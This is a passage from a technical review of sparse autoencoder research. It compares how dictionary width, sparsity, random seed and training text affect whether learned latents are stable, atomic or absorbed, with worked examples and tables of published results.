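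Of these methods, pooling gives the strongest evidence of shared structure, because the runs that produced the latents were not trained to agree. However, its stability is high partly because Gerasimov and colleagues selected the latents for stability. After the brief tuning, some latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often across runs, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction. A stricter test would be to pool two separate sets of runs and compare the resulting dictionaries.

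## Changing the size of the dictionary

Two dictionaries that differ only in their seed have the same number of latents, so ideally they would contain the same ones. A wider dictionary should differ from a narrow one because it has room for rarer concepts. It might keep the narrow one's latents and add new ones, or break up and recombine the narrow one's latents.

Leask and colleagues found that latents often break up and recombine when the dictionary changes size, and concluded that no size gives a canonical set of units. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, reports that most latents in a medium-sized dictionary have a match in every larger one. Both results can be true because the two teams measured different things in different kinds of model.

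### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2. The smallest had 768 latents, and the number doubled with each SAE up to 98,304. They also used two of Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The average number of active latents was between 35 and 44 at every width.

An SAE's output is a sum of separate contributions, so a researcher can take a latent out of one dictionary, with its encoder weights and decoder direction, and put it into another. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. If $A$ is the set of latents kept from the small dictionary and $B$ the set taken from the large one, the stitched output is

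$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i\in A} f_i(x)\,d_i + \sum_{j\in B} g_j(x)\,e_j$$

where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the latents' values, $d_i$ and $e_j$ their decoder directions, and $b$ a weighted average of the two decoder biases, which are almost identical anyway. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each latent in the large dictionary, find its highest decoder cosine with any latent in the small one.
2. Call the latent "novel" if that cosine is below a threshold and a "reconstruction latent" if it is above. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.
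3. Add the novel latents to the small dictionary one by one, and measure the reconstruction error.
4. Link every pair of latents whose cosine exceeds the threshold. In each connected group, replace the latents from the small dictionary with those from the large one.

By the end, the small dictionary has turned into the large one.

Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the small dictionary has one latent, along (1, 0), which reconstructs it as (2, 0) with a squared error of 1. Adding a latent along (0, 1) with a value of 1 removes the error, so this latent adds information the small dictionary lacked. A latent along (0.8, 0.6) with a value of 2.2 has a cosine of 0.8 with the old one. Adding this latent instead gives (3.76, 1.32) and raises the error to 3.2, because both latents account for the first coordinate. Replacing the old latent with it gives (1.76, 1.32), with an error of 0.16.

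The GPT-2 dictionaries behaved much like this. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the experiment, took the 1,536 latents of the second-smallest dictionary and added each one separately to the smallest:

| | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (cosine up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents to the small dictionary lowered the error by almost 10%. One of them responds to "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the small dictionary respond to words like "suggest", "surely" and "protect", and none has a cosine similarity with it above 0.36. When this latent is active, the error is 0.59 higher than usual in the small dictionary and 0.29 higher in the larger one. The small dictionary therefore lacks something the larger one has.

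This is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The novel latents are unlikely to be a side effect of retraining, since 94% of latents passed the threshold when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size. Even the widest dictionary is probably incomplete, because the last doubling still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14.

The other 879 latents each have a close counterpart among the 768 in the small dictionary, so some of them must share one. One cause is splitting. In a reply to a comment on the post, the team described a single weekday latent in the smallest dictionary and separate latents for the individual days in a dictionary of 49,152. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the individual days' directions. Some latents in the larger dictionary also resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests composition. Most swaps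 in step 4 slightly increased the error, but nearly all reduced the number of active latents. Much of the extra width is therefore used to describe the same information with fewer active latents.

The division into novel and reconstruction latents is rough. Nearly a third of the reconstruction latents lowered the error when added, so a lower error doesn't prove that a latent is new. L1 SAEs underestimate activations, and some duplicate latents may lower the error by correcting for that. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the small dictionary contained all three. Adding such a latent would usually duplicate information and raise the error. Only 29 novel latents raised it, so these cases are probably rare here. Bussmann and Leask call their threshold somewhat arbitrary. They put the novel share at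 about 35% overall, although their count for this pair gives 43%.

### Latents made of other latents

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction.

The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which decomposes into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent include sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R. To test these decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. The model picked correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

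The meta-latents also resembled latents in ordinary dictionaries of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. They concluded that latents in large dictionaries are often compositions of latents in smaller ones.

The evidence that features decompose is weaker than the evidence that their directions do. GPT-2 could have a single, indivisible feature for Einstein whose direction lies near those for scientists and Germany because the model treats these concepts similarly in many contexts. A meta-SAE would then return the same decomposition as it would for a true sum of three features. One of the meta-latents for the Android operating system stands for Californian cities, which are associated with Android but are not part of the concept.

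The decompositions are also far from complete. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the unexplained part is typically about two-thirds as long as the direction itself. It could contain what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Four meta-latents could explain only a small part of a set of random directions, so the latents do share structure, but this doesn't show that they contain nothing else.

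Peng, Kleinberg and Garg decomposed in the opposite direction, explaining latents in a small dictionary as mixtures of latents in a large one. Their example of pets, cats and dogs shows how both directions can work. The single family latent is a mixture of the pet, cat and dog atoms, but its cosine with the "pet + cat" latent of a larger dictionary is 0.87, so a meta-SAE could describe "pet + cat" as the family latent plus a small correction. In both experiments, the researchers had to decide in advance which dictionary to treat as more basic.

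### Latents that persist as the dictionary grows

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained TopK SAEs on vectors from two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, mainly so that a search engine can find texts with related meanings. The training data covered about 90 million texts, and the SAEs had nine widths from 512 to 131,072. The number of active latents, $k$, was 32 for widths up to 4,096, 64 for widths above that up to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest widths.

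They call a latent persistent if it has a match in every larger dictionary. They match decoder directions one-to-one with the usual threshold of 0.7, but maximise the number of matches instead of their total similarity. They compare each larger dictionary separately, so a latent's match in one need not resemble its match in the next.

At a width of 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents were persistent. The table shows the Gemini results for the three widths at which the team also trained two more dictionaries, one with a new seed and one with $k$ raised to 128.

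| Width | Larger dictionaries | Matched under a new seed | Persistent | Persistent with $k$ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

The narrowest dictionary shows why retraining with a new seed is not a sufficient test of stability. Fewer than a tenth of its latents disappear under a new seed, but about two-fifths fail to persist as the dictionary grows. Part of this gap arises because a latent needs eight matches to count as persistent, but only one to count as surviving a new seed. The rest is consistent with the view that very small dictionaries contain mixtures of features, which every seed reproduces but wider dictionaries split.

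At a width of 32,768 the pattern reverses. Changing only the seed leaves 45% of the latents without a match, and requiring a match in both larger dictionaries raises that share by only six percentage points. At this size, disagreement between runs may explain most of the apparent effect of width.

As the dictionary grows from 4,096 to 32,768 latents, the number of persistent latents rises from 2,974 to 15,881, but their share falls. Persistent latents tend to be more prevalent than the others, as the recovery principle predicts. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92% of the time.

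Matching by direction makes persistence look somewhat higher than it is. With a threshold of 0.7, the family latent for pets would count as persisting in a dictionary that has only "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", because its cosine with each is 0.87, even though neither is active on all pets. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg instead matched latents by the correlation of their activity, with the same threshold, the figures at 4,096 fell to 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. These are the better figures to quote for using latents as detectors. They can still count some split latents as persisting, since both halves of an evenly split latent can narrowly pass the threshold.

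Larger dictionaries have a similar number of broad latents and more narrow ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg contrast this with k-means clustering, which puts every text into exactly one group, so its groups must shrink as their number rises. An SAE can gain a latent for potatoes without losing its latent for food.

### Parent concepts that vanish and return

To test the prediction that parent concepts lost at middle widths return at large ones, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used three hierarchies with known labels:

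- the first letter and the first two letters of common English words
- the continents and countries of about 69,000 cities
- the classification of about 123,000 species, from kingdom down to genus

For each category, they chose the latent and threshold that best identified its members in half of the data, then tested that choice on the other half. They scored the choice by F1, which is 1 only if the latent is active on every member of the category and on nothing else.

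The average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of all three hierarchies. A wider dictionary offers more latents to choose from, but the scores come from separate test data, so lucky choices don't raise them. No dictionary had a reliable latent for continents unless the researchers embedded questions, such as which continent a city is in, so whether a latent exists can depend on how the text is phrased.

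Words beginning with "a" show the predicted dip. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words that activated the best latent for "a" in the Gemini dictionaries.

| Width | $k$ | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents cover most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Each one's direction has a sizeable component along the direction for "a", so the dictionary still represents the letter, but no single latent covers all the words that begin with it. In the widest dictionary, the general latent covers these words again, and the specific latents remain.

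But $k$ also rises from 32 to 128 between the second and third rows. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained the smaller dictionaries with $k$ = 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. The comparison lacks a wide dictionary with $k$ = 32. If the parent didn't return there, width would have little to do with its return, and the order of events in the table would reflect the training schedule.

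The same problem affects their evidence that latents in very wide dictionaries are less mixed. The median cosine between the latents for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072, but $k$ also doubled between those two widths.

Allowing more active latents brings back parent concepts, but fewer latents persist. In the earlier table, raising $k$ to 128 made the Gemini latents less persistent at all three widths, though some of that drop may come from comparing them with larger dictionaries that still had $k$ = 64.

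Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also searched the widest Gemini dictionary for parent-child pairs of latents without using labels, and found 114,762. One chain runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane. The search shows that broad and narrow latents coexist in large numbers, but it doesn't rule out absorption between them, because a parent had to be active in only about 70% of the child's cases to qualify.

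The largest limitation is the choice of models. An embedding model outputs one vector per text, and it has no later layers that read that vector. The inner layers of a language model handle one token at a time and contain intermediate results that later layers use. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest testing the theory on these layers next. Until someone does, the 70% figure is weak evidence about the dictionaries that safety researchers use to monitor language models.

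### How common absorption is

For language models, the best measurements concern spelling. *A is for Absorption* tests whether latents for first letters, such as "begins with S", cover all the words they should. The test starts with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to recognise the first letter. The next step is to find the latent that does the same job, or several if the concept has split in an obvious way. In one dictionary, for example, one latent covered capital L and another lowercase l. This kind of split does little harm, because a researcher can easily find both halves.

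The test then finds words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents. Such a word counts as a case of absorption if a single other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter and that latent's direction partly aligns with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. If the probe correctly classifies 500 words beginning with S and absorption occurs on 50 of them, the rate is 10%.

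Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope dictionaries and others for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents, 40 of them active on average, had an absorption rate of 0.49. At that rate, someone who relied on the latent for a letter would miss about half the words a simple probe can identify.

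Such figures are probably too low, since the method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed part or the general latent is still weakly active. In a small simulation where the general feature varied in strength, its latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when the specific feature was present, and the latent did not activate when the general feature was a little weaker than usual. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

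The case of "short" also bears on whether latents are sums of separate features. The latent for this word points slightly towards "begins with S", with a cosine of 0.12 to the probe, about a fifth of the general latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly on the word, so it supplies a similar amount of that direction. Removing the latent sharply reduced the model's confidence that "short" begins with S. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect on that confidence. So the model uses the letter component separately from the rest. The meta-SAE decompositions have not been tested this way, although the capital E in "Einstein" may well be the same phenomenon.

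Spelling is a convenient case for studying absorption because questions about a word's spelling have correct answers. It is unknown whether absorption is equally common for concepts such as deception, because nobody has a complete list of the examples on which a latent for such a concept should be active.

### Dictionaries with built-in levels

If sparsity pushes general latents out of wide dictionaries, one remedy is to make the training reward them. Matryoshka SAEs do this by nesting. Bussmann and colleagues divided 65,536 latents into five overlapping groups, consisting of the first 2,048, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all of them. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

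$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ latents. Suppose the latent for "begins with S" is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in the last. If the general latent went silent on "short", the four smaller reconstructions would all lose the letter, and the specific latent couldn't make up for it. Absorption would therefore raise the loss. This protection works only between groups, because two latents in the same group always take part in the same reconstructions.

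With 40 active latents on average, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 in the BatchTopK dictionary to 0.05 in the Matryoshka dictionary. The Matryoshka dictionary needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. However, its explained variance was 70% rather than 72%, and training took about 50% longer. On a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had a general latent for female words that was active on "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, specific latents were active on those names instead of the general one. In a Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000, both the general latent and the specific latents were active on them.

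Forcing latents into levels doesn't by itself explain the drop in absorption, because the test compares the latents with a probe trained on the model itself. But nesting doesn't make a dictionary unique. The designer chooses the group sizes, and they affect which concepts count as general. Matryoshka SAEs largely solve absorption, one of the problems of width, but they agreed less between seeds than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs in the comparison by Song and colleagues.

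Matryoshka SAEs don't record which general latent a specific one belongs to. Researchers usually infer this from activity, treating latent A as the parent of latent B if A is active whenever B is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule produces false parent-child pairs. One latent that was active on a fifth of all tokens, with no clear meaning, appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents. Another responded to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", yet one of its apparent children responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The rule paired them because it ignores how strongly latents are active, and the time latent was weakly active on those words too.

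They add a second condition. If $d^*$ is the direction of a probe trained to detect the child's concept, and $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of child and parent, the pair scores

$$\min(d^*\cdot d_c,\; d^*\cdot d_p)$$

A high score means that both latents help rebuild the child's concept. The latent for political parties fails because the direction for time contributes almost nothing to it.

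Their Tree SAE gives each latent below the top level one parent and sets the latent to zero whenever that parent is inactive. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must reconstruct the input on their own. During training, latents that have stopped firing move to parents whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors. Cao and colleagues report that the Tree SAE finds many more pairs that meet both conditions than other designs do, with similar reconstruction and absorption. The comparison favours their method, since its training enforces the first condition and encourages the second. The gate also ensures that a parent is active whenever one of its children is, whether or not the two concepts are related in the model.

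### Whether the learned hierarchies mean anything

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six kinds of SAE on image representations from three models. They inferred which latents were parents and children from how often latents were active together, except in one design with a built-in tree. They checked whether children were more specific than their parents, whether siblings were alike, and whether parents and children were active together with related strengths. They counted a latent as specific if the images that activated it had similar representations.

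The latents of an ordinary TopK SAE were already well organized by meaning. About a third of them fitted into a hierarchy, most children were more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. Their activations matched the hierarchy less well. When a parent was active, usually none of its children were, and when a parent and child were both active, their activation strengths were largely inconsistent.

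Grandien and colleagues use the term soft absorption for cases where the parent feature stays active but weakens as the child feature strengthens. The simulation in *A is for Absorption* produced the same effect, which a test that only checks whether the parent is inactive would miss. Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption but remained prone to the soft kind. Soft absorption could matter a good deal for safety monitoring, because a monitor that raises an alarm only when the parent's activation passes a threshold may miss the clearest specific cases.

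H-SAE, the design with the built-in tree, gave the most worrying result. Forcing latents into a tree evidently doesn't make the tree correspond to concepts. H-SAE's parents and children were active together, as the design requires, but almost none of the children were more specific than their parents, and many had no clear meaning.

Most hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was a Matryoshka SAE that nests sparsity levels instead of dictionary sizes, reconstructing each image first with a few active latents and then with more. It grouped many kinds of bird together and divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. It also placed swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". CLIP, the model that produced the representations, learned from images paired with captions, so this last grouping may well reflect how CLIP represents the word. A hierarchy that looks wrong to a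 person can still be faithful to the model, and the measures of meaning can't distinguish it from one that misrepresents the model.

The size and shape of the hierarchies hardly changed across three seeds. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the learned structures are not sensitive to the training process, but this goes further than the evidence, because two hierarchies can each have about 2,100 latents and 3,000 links without sharing any of them. Matching the latents across seeds would show whether the same families reappear.

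### How far the two bodies of evidence conflict

Much of the conflict arises because the percentages measure different things. Suppose a dictionary grows from 1,000 to 2,000 latents by keeping every old latent and adding 1,000 new ones. Half the latents in the larger dictionary are novel by the method of Leask and colleagues, while all the latents in the smaller one persist by the method of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg. Novel latents are not evidence against a stable core, and the recovery principle predicts them.

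Splitting and composition are harder to reconcile with a stable core, but the two teams used different sparsity settings. Leask and colleagues kept the number of active latents near 40 while increasing the width 128-fold, whereas Peng, Kleinberg and Garg let the number of active latents rise to 128. Their theory predicts that a wide dictionary with too few active latents will contain mixtures, which is what Leask and colleagues found with the meta-SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right number for Gemma 2 2B is around 200, which also suggests that 40 was too few. So the meta-SAE results may apply only to overly sparse dictionaries, not to wide dictionaries in general. Leask and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

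The remaining disagreement is about what would happen in a very wide dictionary with enough active latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg expect such a dictionary to separate the atoms. Leask and colleagues doubt that a larger SAE will yield a canonical set and advise choosing the width to suit the task. When they tested how well single latents identify known concepts, the best width varied by dataset.

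On present evidence, Leask and colleagues are right about whole dictionaries. Even in the embedding models, nearly half of the latents at a width of 32,768 don't recur when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed, so a dictionary of that size is not unique. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg have the better case about individual latents, since thousands of them persist through every increase in width. These latents may still not be atomic, because two features that nearly always occur together could stay mixed at every width.

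A fair test would be to train dictionaries on the inner layers of a language model, varying the width and the number of active latents separately, and apply stitching, meta-SAEs and activity matching to all of them. If the "Einstein" latent still contained "scientist" when many more latents could be active, the sparsity limit would no longer be a likely explanation. If that component disappeared, the original decomposition would have been a product of the training settings.

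## Changing the training text

Wikipedia and medical exam questions cover different concepts, so dictionaries trained on them should differ somewhat. The Wikipedia dictionary may lack a latent for glandular fever just because Wikipedia rarely mentions the disease. The training text can't explain differences between two runs that vary only in their seed.

Researchers have asked whether dictionaries trained on different text share latents, whether training on specialised text produces latents that training on general text does not, and whether an existing latent behaves the same way in a new domain. These questions are easy to confuse. In particular, a latent can be new to one dictionary without being new to the model.

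### How many latents survive a change of text

The most direct test comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, in which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k$ = 64 on five mixtures of text for each of two embedding models. One mixture contained all 13 datasets. For the other four, they set aside a multilingual dataset and split the remaining 12 into two groups, once by whether a dataset draws on Wikipedia and once at random.

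Between 26 and 59% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in another at the usual decoder cosine threshold of 0.7. Excluding ambiguous matches lowered the range only slightly, to 25 to 57%. Matching latents by their activity instead gave 22 to 49% for Gemini and 29 to 61% for Nemotron.

These ranges mix easy comparisons, where the training texts overlap, with harder ones. Of the ten possible pairs of mixtures, only two have no text in common: Wikipedia and the rest, and the two random halves. The Wikipedia mixture, for example, makes up 47% of the full one. The lower end of each range is therefore a safer guide to what survives a real change of text.

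The random halves differ in content, so they don't show how much two dictionaries disagree when the content is the same. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assigned whole datasets to each half instead of dividing each dataset, and the datasets differ greatly in size. By their published counts, about 84% of the texts in one half come from Wikipedia-based datasets, compared with 44% in the other. The random pair is therefore a milder version of the Wikipedia comparison, and subtracting its disagreement from the Wikipedia pair's would understate the effect of content.

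A better baseline is a pair of dictionaries trained on the same text with different seeds. In the seed test, 87% of latents matched at a width of 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. Suppose about 65% would match at 16,384. If two dictionaries of that width trained on different text share 40% of their latents, the seed accounts for 35 percentage points of the mismatch and the text for another 25. The seed may then matter as much as the choice of text, at least for text as varied as these question-and-answer collections.

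Principal components matched between mixtures much less often than SAE features did. At most 15% of them matched, and the median was 1%, so the SAEs' agreement doesn't just reflect the overall shape of the data. But PCA is a rather weak baseline here, because a full set of components includes many directions along which the activations vary by nearly the same amount, and small differences in the text can rotate these directions a long way. The 15% maximum is therefore more informative than the 1% median.

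The recovery principle predicts that two dictionaries trained on different texts share the features that are common in both. To test this, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg measured how often each latent was strongly active in each text and took the lower of the two rates as its score. A randomly chosen matched latent scored higher than a randomly chosen unmatched one 84 to 93% of the time. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence about the effect of the text in particular, because latents that are rare everywhere also tend to disappear when only the seed changes. A sharper test would compare latents that are equally common in the text their dictionary was trained on but differ in how common they are in the other text.

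### How text affects agreement between seeds

An SAE's reproducibility also depends on the kind of text it is trained on. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents partly because researchers train them on text the model handles badly. They therefore had each model generate its own training text from only the beginning-of-sequence token. For each type of text, they trained two SAEs with different seeds and counted the matching latents.

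For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents matched when the SAEs learned from the model's own text. With three collections of instructions and answers, which the model had not been trained to follow, the figures were 13 to 22%. Text generated by the smaller Pythia 1.4B gave 23%. On Pythia 1.4B itself, however, two of the instruction collections did as well as the model's own text, all at about 71%. Compared with ordinary web text, the model's own text had no advantage:

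| Model | The Pile | FineWeb | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54.1% | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.9% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

The Pile and FineWeb are large text collections drawn wholly or partly from web pages. Cho and colleagues think the generated text may not have been varied enough. The opening tokens of Gemma's generated text covered only 0.4% of the vocabulary. With one pair of seeds per cell, differences of one or two percentage points mean little. The fall from over 50% to about 10% in the larger models is much greater than any effect of the text. However, the SAEs for those models were also trained with lower learning rates and on at most 150 million tokens, so they may just have needed longer training.

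The amount of text also matters, though this can be hard to see from the usual quality scores. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, one ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved 99.3% of the model's predictive performance, measured against deleting the activations, while the reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens preserved 99.5%. Scores for finding a known concept with one latent, or for changing the model's behaviour by removing latents, were also often close, and sometimes better with less text.

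The latents themselves took much longer to stabilize. For a ReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 28% passed the strict test on both encoder and decoder at 5 million tokens and 47% at 50 million. The BatchTopK figures mentioned earlier were 2% and 29%. Even when the encoder and decoder both matched a latent to the same counterpart, the two latents could have different meanings. One latent responded to words about cancer and medical research at 5 million tokens, while its counterpart in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

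Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge to the same dictionary as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that every best solution has the same latents. The second assumption is close to the conclusion, so the theorem mainly shows that more text of the same kind need not make the runs agree if several dictionaries fit the activations equally well.

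The choice of training activations from a given text also matters. In the same study, choosing activations that were as different from one another as possible, instead of at random, raised their average length by 29% at the smallest budget. The resulting latents had better explanations in 79% of comparisons, but the dictionaries reconstructed ordinary activations less well. A dictionary may therefore be easier to explain because it was trained on unusual activations.

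### Dictionaries for a single domain

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent*, found that SAEs trained on pretraining text failed to capture a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data succeeded. The model refused such requests in both cases, so an auditor with only the SAEs trained on pretraining text could have searched for a refusal latent, found none, and wrongly concluded that the model did not represent refusal.

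O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite that result to argue for training dictionaries on a single domain. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At the same width and sparsity, these dictionaries explained about 15 to 20% more variance on medical text than Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries. The medical dictionaries had latents for infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever), taste sensations and hair cells in the ear. Typical Gemma Scope latents on the same text responded to the word "often", to forms of "get", or to "a" and "an".

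O'Neill and colleagues also tested how well a linear map could predict each SAE's reconstruction error from the original activation. If the map predicts the error well, the dictionary has probably missed some linear features. The medical SAEs had smaller errors that were harder to predict, which suggests that these SAEs had captured more of the linear structure in medical text.

This is good evidence that a domain dictionary describes its domain better, but weaker evidence that it contains concepts the general one lacks. A dictionary that uses all its latents for medical text can reduce its error by dividing familiar concepts more finely, without finding new ones. The example latents are also selected, and O'Neill and colleagues explained and scored latents on the same collection they used for training. Their conclusion that a reasonably sized dictionary can learn every feature a domain needs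 is too strong. Low error doesn't show whether another seed would give the same latents.

Training a separate dictionary for each domain also makes the results hard to combine. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, keep the general SAE fixed and train a small second SAE on what it misses. If $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ the general SAE's reconstruction, the second SAE reads $x$ but learns to predict the error:

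$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

where $\hat{e}$ is its prediction. For example, suppose the general SAE has a latent along (1, 0) and reconstructs (2, 1) as (2, 0). The error is (0, 1), so the second SAE learns a latent in that direction and leaves the old one alone.

Koriagin and colleagues started with an SAE on the language model Qwen 2.5 7B that had about 50 active latents. They added 1,024 latents, with five active at a time, and compared this with fine-tuning the whole SAE on the new domain. The table gives the share of variance explained. On general text, the original SAE explained 71.9%.

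| Domain | Original SAE | With boosting | Fully fine-tuned | Fully fine-tuned, on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 83.7% | 44.8% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% | 51.5% |

Boosting changed the result on general text by at most 0.2 percentage points. Full fine-tuning fitted each domain best, but the SAE lost much of what it had learned. Latents in a dictionary of fixed size do change when the training text changes.

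Koriagin and colleagues put the 1,024 latents that had changed most during fine-tuning into the original SAE. On Russian text, this raised explained variance from 45.5% to only 50.5%, while the fully fine-tuned SAE reached 82.9%. Much of the adaptation may therefore consist of small changes to many latents that work together, rather than the addition of a distinct set of latents for the new domain. Adding 1,024 random latents and training only those did about as well as boosting, but left more latents active.

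The second SAE's effect on general text also depends on how long it trains. With fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce explained variance on that text by up to 31%, while with more than 200 million the effect was below 1%. An undertrained latent may therefore look specific to chemistry in a list of its strongest chemical examples but also be active on unrelated text.

### Telling a new latent from an old one

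A latent that turns up only after training on medical text invites the claim that it reveals something new about the model. Several duller explanations come first:

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| An old latent has a new index or description | Compare direction and activity with the old dictionary, on both kinds of text |
| An old latent has split | See whether one old latent is active on nearly all the new latent's inputs |
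| The new latent combines old ones | Try to rebuild its direction from several old directions |
| The concept was too rare in the old text | Train a much wider general dictionary, or add text about the concept |
| The latent depends on the seed | Retrain both dictionaries with other seeds |

When a domain dictionary has many apparently new latents, the most likely explanation is the seed. In the Gemini embeddings, changing only the seed leaves about 45% of latents unmatched at a dictionary size of 32,768. If 60% of the latents in a domain dictionary had no match in a general one of that size, the seed could therefore account for most of them. Short training can also leave latents unmatched. The medical SAEs were trained on about 50 million tokens, and at that length only 29% of Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK latents strictly matched those from a longer run on the same kind of text. A low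 match rate between a medical dictionary and Gemma Scope would therefore be weak evidence that the medical text produced new features.

Splits are easy to miss because the evidence depends on the text used for the comparison. In the idealised split of Suvorikova and colleagues, each new latent's co-activation with the old latent is the square root of its share of the old latent's energy. Suppose a latent for viral infections splits, and one of the new latents is for glandular fever, which accounts for 1% of the old latent's energy on general text and half on a set of exam questions. The co-activation is then 0.1 on general text and 0.71 on the exam questions. With a threshold of 0.7, the glandular fever latent would count as new on general text but old on the exam questions.

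The frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues found, roughly 1 divided by the number of live latents, is a guide to whether a dictionary will have a latent for a rare concept. If a disease occurs once in a million tokens of web text and once in 5,000 tokens of medical text, a medical dictionary with 16,384 live latents should usually have a latent for it, while a general dictionary would need close to a million. The model may represent the disease the same way in both cases. This difference in frequency is probably the best explanation for many domain latents, and it makes them useful discoveries for the person reading the dictionary.

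Koriagin and colleagues compared five of their new chemistry latents with the nearest directions in the original SAE. The original latents closest to "oxygen in chemical contexts" responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk, so the original SAE seems to have lacked that feature. But the original latent closest to "chemistry energy values" responded to chemical reaction terms, so the new latent could be a narrower version of the original one.

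Their method also makes low cosines likely. The second SAE trains on what the old latents fail to reconstruct, so its directions will tend to differ from theirs. As with the novel latents in the stitching experiments, a new latent that has a low cosine and reduces reconstruction error may still be a combination of old latents or a correction to their strength.

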